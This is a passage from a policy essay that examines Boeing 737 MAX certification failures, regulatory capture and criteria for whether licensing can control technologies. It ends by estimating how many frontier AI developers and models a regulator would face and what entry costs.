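Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

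Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new model without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if regulators required that training. The House committee found that Boeing repeatedly withheld information about MCAS from the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Four designated employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
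| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | A designated employee agreed to the plan, again with no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS for low speeds, and within hours Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who approved the removal didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
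| 2016 | A designated employee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The employee didn't tell the FAA |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. The committee accepted that Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the 2012 test.

The FAA meanwhile delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, including some of the safety documents on MCAS. It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

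### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

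The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, again after a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Airlines around the world then stopped flying the model for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

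### Capture or ignorance?

The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. It found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was later testing the repaired MAX. In an FAA survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so the survey may overstate the discontent.

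The Department of Transportation's inspector general gave a somewhat different account in 2021, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) adds that an outside reviewer couldn't have understood the system from the documents Boeing submitted.

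Ignorance explains the approval of MCAS better than capture does, because FAA managers couldn't overrule their specialists about a danger the specialists didn't know about. Capture better explains the disputes over rudder cables and lightning. Ignorance and capture were probably both worse because Boeing was so large and knew so much more than the office overseeing it.

### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers may not stop those people from talking to FAA staff. The law also allows larger fines for pressuring them. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle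 two cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The law kept delegation, and the pressure continued. In an FAA survey after the law passed, 35 percent of a small sample of Boeing's designated employees described an environment that didn't support their independence, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still open, including one on how the FAA should handle new technology in old designs.

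Congress also exempted two Boeing models from one of its own deadlines. From the end of 2022, the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which the MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked. When Boeing was about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements. According to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), the law's requirements considerably lengthened the certification of the MAX 7, which received its certificate on 3 August 2026.

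### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that workers had left out four bolts. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

Other reviews found similar weaknesses. Congress had ordered one of them before the blowout, and its panel read 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made retaliation harder but still possible. The inspector general later found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved problems in Boeing's factories, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's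 *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a more believable penalty than revocation because airlines kept receiving aircraft while Boeing lost the chance to expand. But the limit was weaker than it looked, since Boeing made fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike. The FAA later raised the limit to 42 and then, in May 2026, to 47 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*).

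In July 2026 the FAA also restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, which it had restricted since 2019 and 2022 respectively. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found Boeing's results comparable to those of FAA inspectors. The comparison is useful evidence, though Boeing's staff may have been unusually careful during the review. The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. Boeing still has to complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

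### Punishing a company the country needs

In October 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the small Florida firm that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had settled 13 enforcement investigations in 2015 with an initial payment of $12 million, about 0.015 percent of its gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred. The two firms' violations differed, but it's hard to imagine the FAA shutting down Boeing.

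The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution in a settlement worth $2.5 billion, much of it compensation for airlines. In May 2024 it told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department promised not to prosecute in exchange for $1.1 billion and reforms, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

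Families of the victims challenged the outcome and lost. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the court had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest, and in May the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The families' lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit rejected a challenge to the 2021 agreement as too early in 2023 and as too late in 2026.

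The case doesn't show whether Boeing's importance or the risk of an acquittal mattered more to the department. A company can lose its government contracts if it is convicted, and Boeing is a major military supplier. But the department told the judge that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to Fortune (2025), and a jury had acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Boeing has faced some punishment. The 20-month grounding cost it more than $20 billion by most estimates, and lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash and the door plug were still going on in August 2026. A regulator can ground one model even if it can't close the company, but the FAA grounded this one only after two crashes.

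### How a licence can keep competitors out

Licensing can also cause the concentration that makes regulation harder. Stephen Ryan measured this in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), a study of American cement makers. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 imposed new permit requirements on their plants. Ryan estimated that the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, and that consumers and firms together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result. A conventional estimate would count only what firms spend on compliance and conclude that existing firms lost. Ryan found that they gained, because they faced less competition. (His figures don't include the benefits of cleaner air.)

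The FDA's campaign against old, unapproved medicines had similar effects. Colchicine, a gout drug, cost about 9 cents a tablet before the FDA approved one company's version in 2009 and ordered the others off the market. The price rose to $4.85. The company's research did benefit patients by showing that a lower dose worked as well with fewer side effects. In a 2017 study of 34 drugs in the campaign, Ravi Gupta and colleagues found a median price increase of 37 percent. Seventeen of the drugs were in shortage in the two years before the FDA acted or approved a version, and 25 were in the two years after. Shortages of many other drugs were also increasing at the time, so the campaign may not have caused all of them.

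### Does less competition make products less safe?

A shortage can harm patients just as a bad drug can, and a company with no competitors has less reason to improve its product. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, found that after England let patients choose their hospital in 2006, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. The government fixed prices, so hospitals had to compete on quality.

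Competition can make safety worse when customers want something dangerous to other people. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found in 2013 that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Drivers wanted to pass and could go elsewhere if they failed.

Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to rush the 737 MAX and to avoid requiring extra pilot training, which airlines didn't want either. But after the crashes, airlines couldn't easily punish Boeing because Airbus had no aircraft to spare. A third manufacturer might have increased the pressure on Boeing to cut corners, but made it easier for airlines to punish Boeing for doing so.

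### Ways to keep a regulator independent

An independent accident investigator can criticise the regulator as well as the firm. The NTSB did this in 2014, when it found that Boeing hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire on the 787 and that the FAA had failed to notice. But the board can only make recommendations, and its warning didn't prevent a similar failure with MCAS.

Foreign authorities provide a second check. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. They were less useful before the crashes. EASA, the EU's regulator, accepted the aircraft in 2017 without discovering the problem. A foreign authority that relies on the same documents from the manufacturer may make the same mistake.

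The evidence for rotating inspectors is better. In a study of Florida restaurants, Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 percent more violations than a returning one. The NRC has long moved its resident inspectors to other plants after a few years for similar reasons. Frequent rotation would have been harder at the FAA's Boeing office, because it had so few senior engineers and each needed time to learn a complicated aircraft.

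It also matters who chooses and pays the inspector. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

Fees from the industry could pay for more government experts. If the FAA hired 100 more engineers at $250,000 a year each and spread the cost over Boeing's MAX production of 47 a month, it would add about $44,000 per aircraft, each of which sells for tens of millions of dollars. The FDA has charged drug companies since 1992, and its reviews became much faster after it hired staff with the money. But the companies negotiated review deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before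 a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Fees are therefore safer if the firms can't set conditions on how the agency uses them.

Governments can also pay to keep a second supplier. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. When Boeing's Starliner capsule developed thruster problems on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA sent it home without a crew and brought its two astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule. NASA was a customer, not a regulator, but it could refuse the risk because it had another way to bring the astronauts home. A second supplier is much less useful if, like Airbus, it has a long waiting list.

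### Too many firms or too few

Licensing therefore needs a minimum number of firms as well as the maximum set by inspection capacity. In the earlier example, with 10 percent spare capacity, a threat to close one firm becomes believable at about ten firms. If the agency can make two inspections a year and the fine is four times what a firm saves by breaking the rules, inspections and fines can keep at most eight firms compliant. An industry small enough for the agency to inspect would then have too few firms for the threat of revocation to be believable.

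Hiring more inspectors raises the number of firms a regulator can oversee, and spare capacity lowers the number it needs for a threat of closure to be credible. If each firm could increase its output by 30 percent instead of 10, the regulator could credibly threaten to close one of only four, because the other three could replace most of the lost output.

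## The criteria proposed for judging whether licensing can work

Scholars have used several features, including the number of firms, to predict whether governments can control a technology. Most of the recent lists of such features come from people asking whether AI resembles something governments already control. These lists often treat licences, treaties and voluntary codes together, so not all of their criteria fit safety licences equally well.

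### Where the lists come from

Vermeer compared four technologies, which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He scored each technology on four criteria and acknowledged that other criteria matter too.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
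| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vermeer considers nuclear governance mostly successful and encryption a warning, but the two differ in only one row of his table, the barriers to competing. All four technologies get a "yes" for physical assets, presumably because even encryption runs on computers. Yet he writes that nobody can easily control the software and knowledge that make up most of encryption. It would be more useful to ask whether the physical assets are scarce, like enrichment plants, or common, like ordinary computers.

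Genetic engineering is harder to explain from this table, because it had low barriers and scientists controlled it anyway, at least for a time. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create microbes that cause cancer. Leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories observed it without any licensing requirement until participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming. Vermeer attributes the success to a fairly small group of researchers who agreed on the risks, a condition he discusses at length but leaves out of the table. Many more people had a stake in gene editing by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, whose creation violated Chinese rules.

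Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, ranks technologies by how easily outsiders could detect a hidden programme. He ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, because satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal the work. Biological weapons are in the middle. A good laboratory may be enough to make one, but the makers might give themselves away by ordering suspicious DNA, running large trials or vaccinating their own population. He ranks AI as the hardest to detect, because a rented computer cluster looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

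Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, would put the largest AI projects elsewhere on that scale. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a big training run a reasonably visible industrial event, because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Daley means the largest training runs. A technology's place on the scale therefore depends on which version of it a government wants to license. The scale is also of little use for judging firms that operate openly, since a regulator in their own country can demand records and question staff.

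Koonin thinks three constraints will defeat attempts to hold back AI development worldwide. The first is detection. The second is national self-interest. He says countries tend to keep agreements only until compliance becomes a burden, and gives climate treaties as an example. The third is the breadth of AI's benefits, which he expects to turn doctors, farmers and programmers against any lasting restraint.

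The third constraint seems much weaker for a safety licence than for a ban. Airliners and medicines benefit nearly everyone, and governments have licensed both for decades without much public resistance because people still get the products that pass. Broad benefits become an obstacle when approval is so slow or rare that the licence works as a ban, as it did for flavoured e-cigarettes. Koonin himself considers it feasible to regulate the use of AI within a country.

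*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models, takes the FAA's type certificate as its main pattern and gives five reasons why something similar might suit AI:

- Developers all go through much the same stages, so a regulator can place checkpoints between them.
- The possible harm is so large that society should tolerate very little risk.
- Few models are powerful enough to need approval.
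- Developers know much more about their models than officials do.
- New behaviour can appear after release, so somebody needs the power to order a recall.

The proposal describes its own weak points. Nobody has a complete list of what a safe model must do, or reliable experiments to show that it does. If training gets cheaper, the regulator may have more applications than it can handle. A firm could also falsify its results, use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one it tested.

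The fourth reason is surprising because Shavell counted a firm's better knowledge as an argument for lawsuits and against regulation. The two views can both be right, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a judgment-proof firm use what it knows, whereas an approval requirement forces the firm to hand over evidence before it gets approval. But the requirement helps only if officials can tell good evidence from bad.

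*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven industries for precedents for regulating AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them. It concentrates on industries where an accident could do great damage, reach many people, spread quickly and be hard to remedy, and where the government already oversees a product before its sale. It selects dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. An appendix covers research reactors and experimental aircraft, where a crash can kill everyone on board but the harm doesn't spread.

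All three chosen regimes control a physical substance. For example, a company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people who will receive it. Nobody could promise similar limits for a program that is free to download. An industry that might do much the same harm as AI can therefore still be much easier to license.

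An older list separates these two questions. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, edited a 2012 book in which specialists rated 14 technologies as high, medium or low. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, they rated the risk of misuse by how accessible the technology was, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm this would do and how soon it might happen. They rated "governability" separately, by how mature the technology was, how fast it was advancing, how far it had spread between countries, how many scientific disciplines it combined, and whether it was mostly hardware or information.

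Chemical microprocess devices, which are miniature equipment for making chemicals, were the only technology rated high on both risk and governability. Sprinkle (2013), in a review of Tucker's book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, points out that someone could use them to make chemical weapons in a space too small for remote sensors to detect as a chemical plant. Although the devices are hardware, they aren't easy to find once people own them, so a regulator would probably have to control their sale.

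### Which criteria recur

The table sorts the criteria by whether they measure the need for control or its tractability. A few bear on both.

| Criterion | Used by | Need or tractability | Could an outsider score it from public data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reach of the harm | Vermeer, *Certified Safe*, Stix and colleagues, Tucker | Need | Only roughly, before an accident |
| Speed of the harm and difficulty of undoing it | Stix and colleagues, *Certified Safe* | Both | Partly, from past accidents and recalls |
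| Firms knowing more than officials | *Certified Safe* | Both | Hardly |
| Cost of entry, or number of firms or products | Vermeer, *Certified Safe*, Tucker | Tractability | Yes |
| Physical inputs or other detectable signs | Vermeer, Koonin, Tucker | Tractability | Mostly |
| Standard stages of development | *Certified Safe* | Tractability | Partly |
| Maturity and rate of change | Tucker | Tractability | Mostly |
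| Military uses or broad civilian benefits | Vermeer, Koonin | Both | Yes |
| National self-interest | Koonin | Tractability across borders | Partly |

Severity of harm is the most common criterion, but it measures only how useful a licence would be. Among the criteria for whether licensing can work, entry cost and physical inputs appear most often. They are also among the easiest to score, using company accounts, prices and trade statistics. Their popularity is weak evidence that they are good criteria, since several of the writers were thinking of the same case, nuclear weapons.

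Adding all these criteria together would be a mistake, because the difficulty of undoing harm both strengthens the case for licensing and makes it harder to enforce. If nobody can recall a product, a government has more reason to examine it before release, but the regulator has little power over anyone who releases it without permission.

The proposed criteria do not separately include whether officials can test safety, although *Certified Safe* treats this as perhaps the most troubling challenge. Coglianese and Lazer's work on what governments can measure suggests that any list of criteria should include it.

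### Six industries scored

Four features cover most of what the lists and earlier cases suggest about whether licensing can work. In the table, a score of 2 means the feature makes licensing easier, 1 means it helps somewhat, and 0 means it doesn't help.

| | Few firms, costly entry | Physical things to find | Slow to copy | Testable before approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 2: two dominant makers | 2: large aircraft with full records | 2: a rival needs billions of dollars | 1: parts are testable, rare failures aren't | 7 |
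| Power reactors | 2: 95 in the United States | 2: uranium and a large site | 2: construction takes years | 0: too few, and too varied | 6 |
| New medicines | 1: many firms, but costly trials | 1: visible products, often ordinary ingredients | 1: competent chemists can copy many | 2: controlled trials | 5 |
| E-cigarettes | 0: thousands of products | 1: visible devices, but easy to source | 1: easy to imitate, but someone must make and ship each one | 1: short studies show who quits, not long-term harm | 3 |
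| Encryption software | 0: one programmer can write it | 0: runs on ordinary computers | 0: copies cost nothing | 2: officials could check the key length | 2 |
| Banks | 1: over 4,000 in the United States, each needing substantial capital | 0: mostly electronic records | 1: methods are easy to copy, depositors' trust isn't | 0: safety depends on the economy and changes daily | 2 |

(For encryption, the last feature concerns whether officials could judge what they cared about, which was whether American intelligence could break the code. They could, and it didn't save the controls.)

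The scores put the first five industries in a plausible order, but the score for banks is harder to explain. Banks tie with encryption, yet governments have licensed them for generations with some success. Few firms try to run an ordinary bank without a licence, and no American depositor has lost insured money since federal deposit insurance began in 1934. Still, more than 460 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and examiners knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't prevent its collapse in 2023.

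Koonin explains this by calling the banking system "jurisdictionally captive". A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, all of which the state supplies or controls. Without them it would struggle to attract depositors or make payments. The state has in effect created a chokepoint that it controls, even though banking has no special material to count.

The dependence on deposit insurance has limits, because money-market funds offer savers something much like a bank account without needing it. In September 2008 savers rushed to withdraw from these funds, and the US Treasury had to guarantee them temporarily.

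We could add a fifth feature, whether a firm depends on something that the state or other careful institutions control. Airliners get 2 because they need approval in their main export markets, medicines get 2 because they need doctors, pharmacists and insurers, and reactors get 2 because they can't leave the country. Banks also get 2, while e-cigarettes and encryption get 0. Banks would then have a total of 4, e-cigarettes 3 and encryption 2, so all four industries that governments have licensed with some success would score higher than the two that they haven't.

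### Why a good fit proves little

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fifth feature was added after the first four misclassified banks. With so few cases, it is easy to find a criterion that fits. A criterion that assigned each industry a yes or no by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. Someone who tried 20 such criteria would have a 27 percent chance (1 − (63/64)²⁰) of finding at least one that did. A fair test would need industries that were not used to choose the criteria.

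The published lists have a similar weakness, because the way they chose cases would not reveal how often industries with the same features resist control. Vermeer chose cases that people were already talking about, and Stix and colleagues chose only industries with oversight in place. *Certified Safe* begins with two agencies that it describes as highly successful.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is more systematic. It has rules for which technologies to include and a code book for scoring them, and it applies both to 24 kinds of armament. The scores cover how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely a technology is used in armed forces and the economy. Agreements hardly ever emerged for technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Daley uses this work to contrast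 missile silos, which are large and fixed, with fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. But Vaynman and Volpe studied arms control between states. An inspector from a rival country may learn military secrets, which is much less of a worry when a government inspects its own firms.

Applying clear rules still takes some judgement. The reviewer for the Arms Control Association asks whether another group of equally qualified experts would have given Tucker's 14 technologies the same ratings. Even the contributors had doubts. Sprinkle mentions one who objected that DNA fits neither category because it is both information and a physical thing. Having two panels score the same industries separately would at least show where they disagree.

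Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one task can make up for any weakness in another. Suppose a regulator finds 90 percent of unsafe firms, recognises the danger at 90 percent of the firms it finds, keeps track of 90 percent of the firms it recognises as dangerous, and stops 90 percent of the firms it tracks. It stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of all unsafe firms. A regulator that does the first three tasks perfectly but can stop only 10 percent of the firms it tracks has an average of 77.5 percent across the four tasks, but it stops only 10 percent of all unsafe firms.

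Features can substitute for one another within a task. A regulator can find a bank through its need for deposit insurance instead of through a physical input, and resident inspectors partly make up for the lack of a conclusive safety test for reactors. It is therefore better to ask whether anything makes each of the four tasks possible. Adding up the features is useful mainly as a rough first look.

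### When licensing changes the score

A low score might also discourage a government from starting a licensing regime that would have worked. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, more than 100 people died while the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining medicine. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

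Medicines in 1937 would have scored about 3 on the original four features, the same as e-cigarettes today. The products were visible, and chemists needed some skill to copy them. But entry was cheap because companies didn't have to run trials, and the modern randomised drug trial was about a decade away. Much of the industry's present score comes from licensing itself, which made entry expensive and gave companies a reason to pay for better tests. The same happened to some extent in aviation after 1926.

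A licence won't necessarily transform an industry. Drug makers in 1937 already sold many of their products through doctors and pharmacists, who could refuse unapproved ones. The e-cigarette market had no such gatekeepers, and most of it stayed outside the rules.

Scores can also fall over time. In 1965 encryption would have scored well on the number of users and the cost of entry, because governments did almost all of it. Thirty years later, a programmer with a home computer could give encryption software away. Vermeer notes a similar change by marking the internet's barriers as decreasing. A score without a date can therefore mislead. If a government would take five years to set up a licensing agency, the likely score in five years matters more than today's.

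### Are nuclear analogies any use?

Most discussions of how to control AI mention nuclear technology, though many critics object to the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, it changes quickly, and private companies do most of the development. Experts disagree about its dangers, whereas the dangers of nuclear weapons were clear after Hiroshima.

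The historical evidence is also limited, because there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can observe how many more countries would have built a bomb without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that several of its uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between countries. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan for AI that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. Finally, ambitious plans are easier to propose now because governments have discussed such plans before.

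The first two uses are reasonable if people treat what they learn as a hypothesis. The third is weaker, because governments can take a bad plan seriously. Hatz's sample may also make the analogy look more useful than it is. She included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, which would leave out many writers who think the comparison is poor.

One hypothesis from nuclear history is that controls last when they apply to an input that is scarce, detectable and hard to replace. We can check this against other industries. CFCs fit fairly well, though the arrival of replacements also helped. Methamphetamine ingredients fit too, since they were easy to replace and the controls on them soon failed. Banking suggests that regulators can sometimes manage without such an input. An analogy that holds up across comparisons like these is a better reason to look for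 a scarce input in AI than the nuclear case alone.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses aviation and medicine as examples of independent testing and shared accident reports, but notes that AI's abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in a drug or an aircraft.

Daley describes the lesson of arms control for AI as "methodological, not strategic". Rivals in AI may have less reason to accept limits than the nuclear powers did, but their inspectors would face a similar problem, because the access that reveals cheating can also reveal secrets. Measurement doesn't determine how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government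 based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

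## How frontier AI scores on these features

*Frontier AI* is awkward to score because it means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and those models keep changing. A reactor from the 1980s is still a reactor and still needs uranium, but the best AI model of 2024 is now an ordinary product that much smaller companies can match.

### How many developers there are

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three companies at the frontier, "maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to steps under the White House's AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, which is mainly a chip designer, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft also trains models and isn't among the six, but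 it has agreed to let the government test its models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS.

China has at least as many developers. In September 2026 American security agencies named six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on copying. Others, such as Huawei, also train large models, as does Mistral in France. A generous worldwide count is 15 or 20 companies, which is more than the number that make large airliners but far fewer than America's 4,000 banks. An American regulator would have no direct authority over roughly half of these developers.

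The regulator's workload also depends on the number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass various thresholds of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They assumed the industry's total computing would grow about fourfold a year and developers would divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

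| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14–16 models a year | 6–35 |

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, but the threshold in the last row rises with the largest training run, so the number of models it covers stays fairly steady. If examining one model took ten people six months, examining 15 models a year would take 75 full-time examiners. The FAA's certification service had more than 1,300 people during the 737 MAX's certification, so a well-funded agency should be able to handle the number of frontier models.

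The counts behind these forecasts are uncertain because most developers keep their training compute secret, so the research group Epoch AI has to estimate it. Kumar and Manning started from an estimate of two public models above 10²⁶ in April 2025, and CSIS reports that Epoch was tracking only three in May 2026, which is slow progress towards 81. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

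### What it costs to enter

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch's Josh You. Very few companies could raise that much.

A training run costs much less. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a similar projection of about $155 million in 2024, falling to $31 million by 2029.

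A run of that size would cost less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Anthropic presumably spends the rest on experiments, other models and answering customers' requests. Leading the industry therefore costs far more than training one good model.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI isn't a natural monopoly, partly because the cost of training a model is small relative to the market. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, as one railway can serve a small town. AI resembles one in that training a model is expensive while answering a question is cheap. But OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, while GPT-4 cost it roughly $100 million to train and some people guessed $1 billion for GPT-5.

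Goldstein and Salib also argue that following the leaders is cheap. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the training run for V3, a late-2024 model that performed far better than the original GPT-4. Training methods improve quickly, and a model's performance rises slowly as its developer adds compute, so a follower can spend much less than the leader and end up only a little behind. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again.

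The earlier formula for the number of firms, √(*S/f*), shows how much this matters. If customers spend $100 billion on a generation of frontier models and each developer must spend $10 billion to compete, the market supports three firms. At $1 billion each it supports ten. If the market for older, cheaper models is worth only $1 billion but entry costs $5 million, it supports 14. (The market sizes are invented.)

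This argument seems strong for followers but weaker for leaders, whose spending has grown enormously even as the cost of reaching any given level of capability has fallen. Lower entry costs help a regulator in one way, because more competitors make a threat to revoke a licence more believable. But a company that entered for $5 million has little to lose in court, and it can rent chips by the hour instead of running a factory that officials could find.

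### What the chip supply chain reveals

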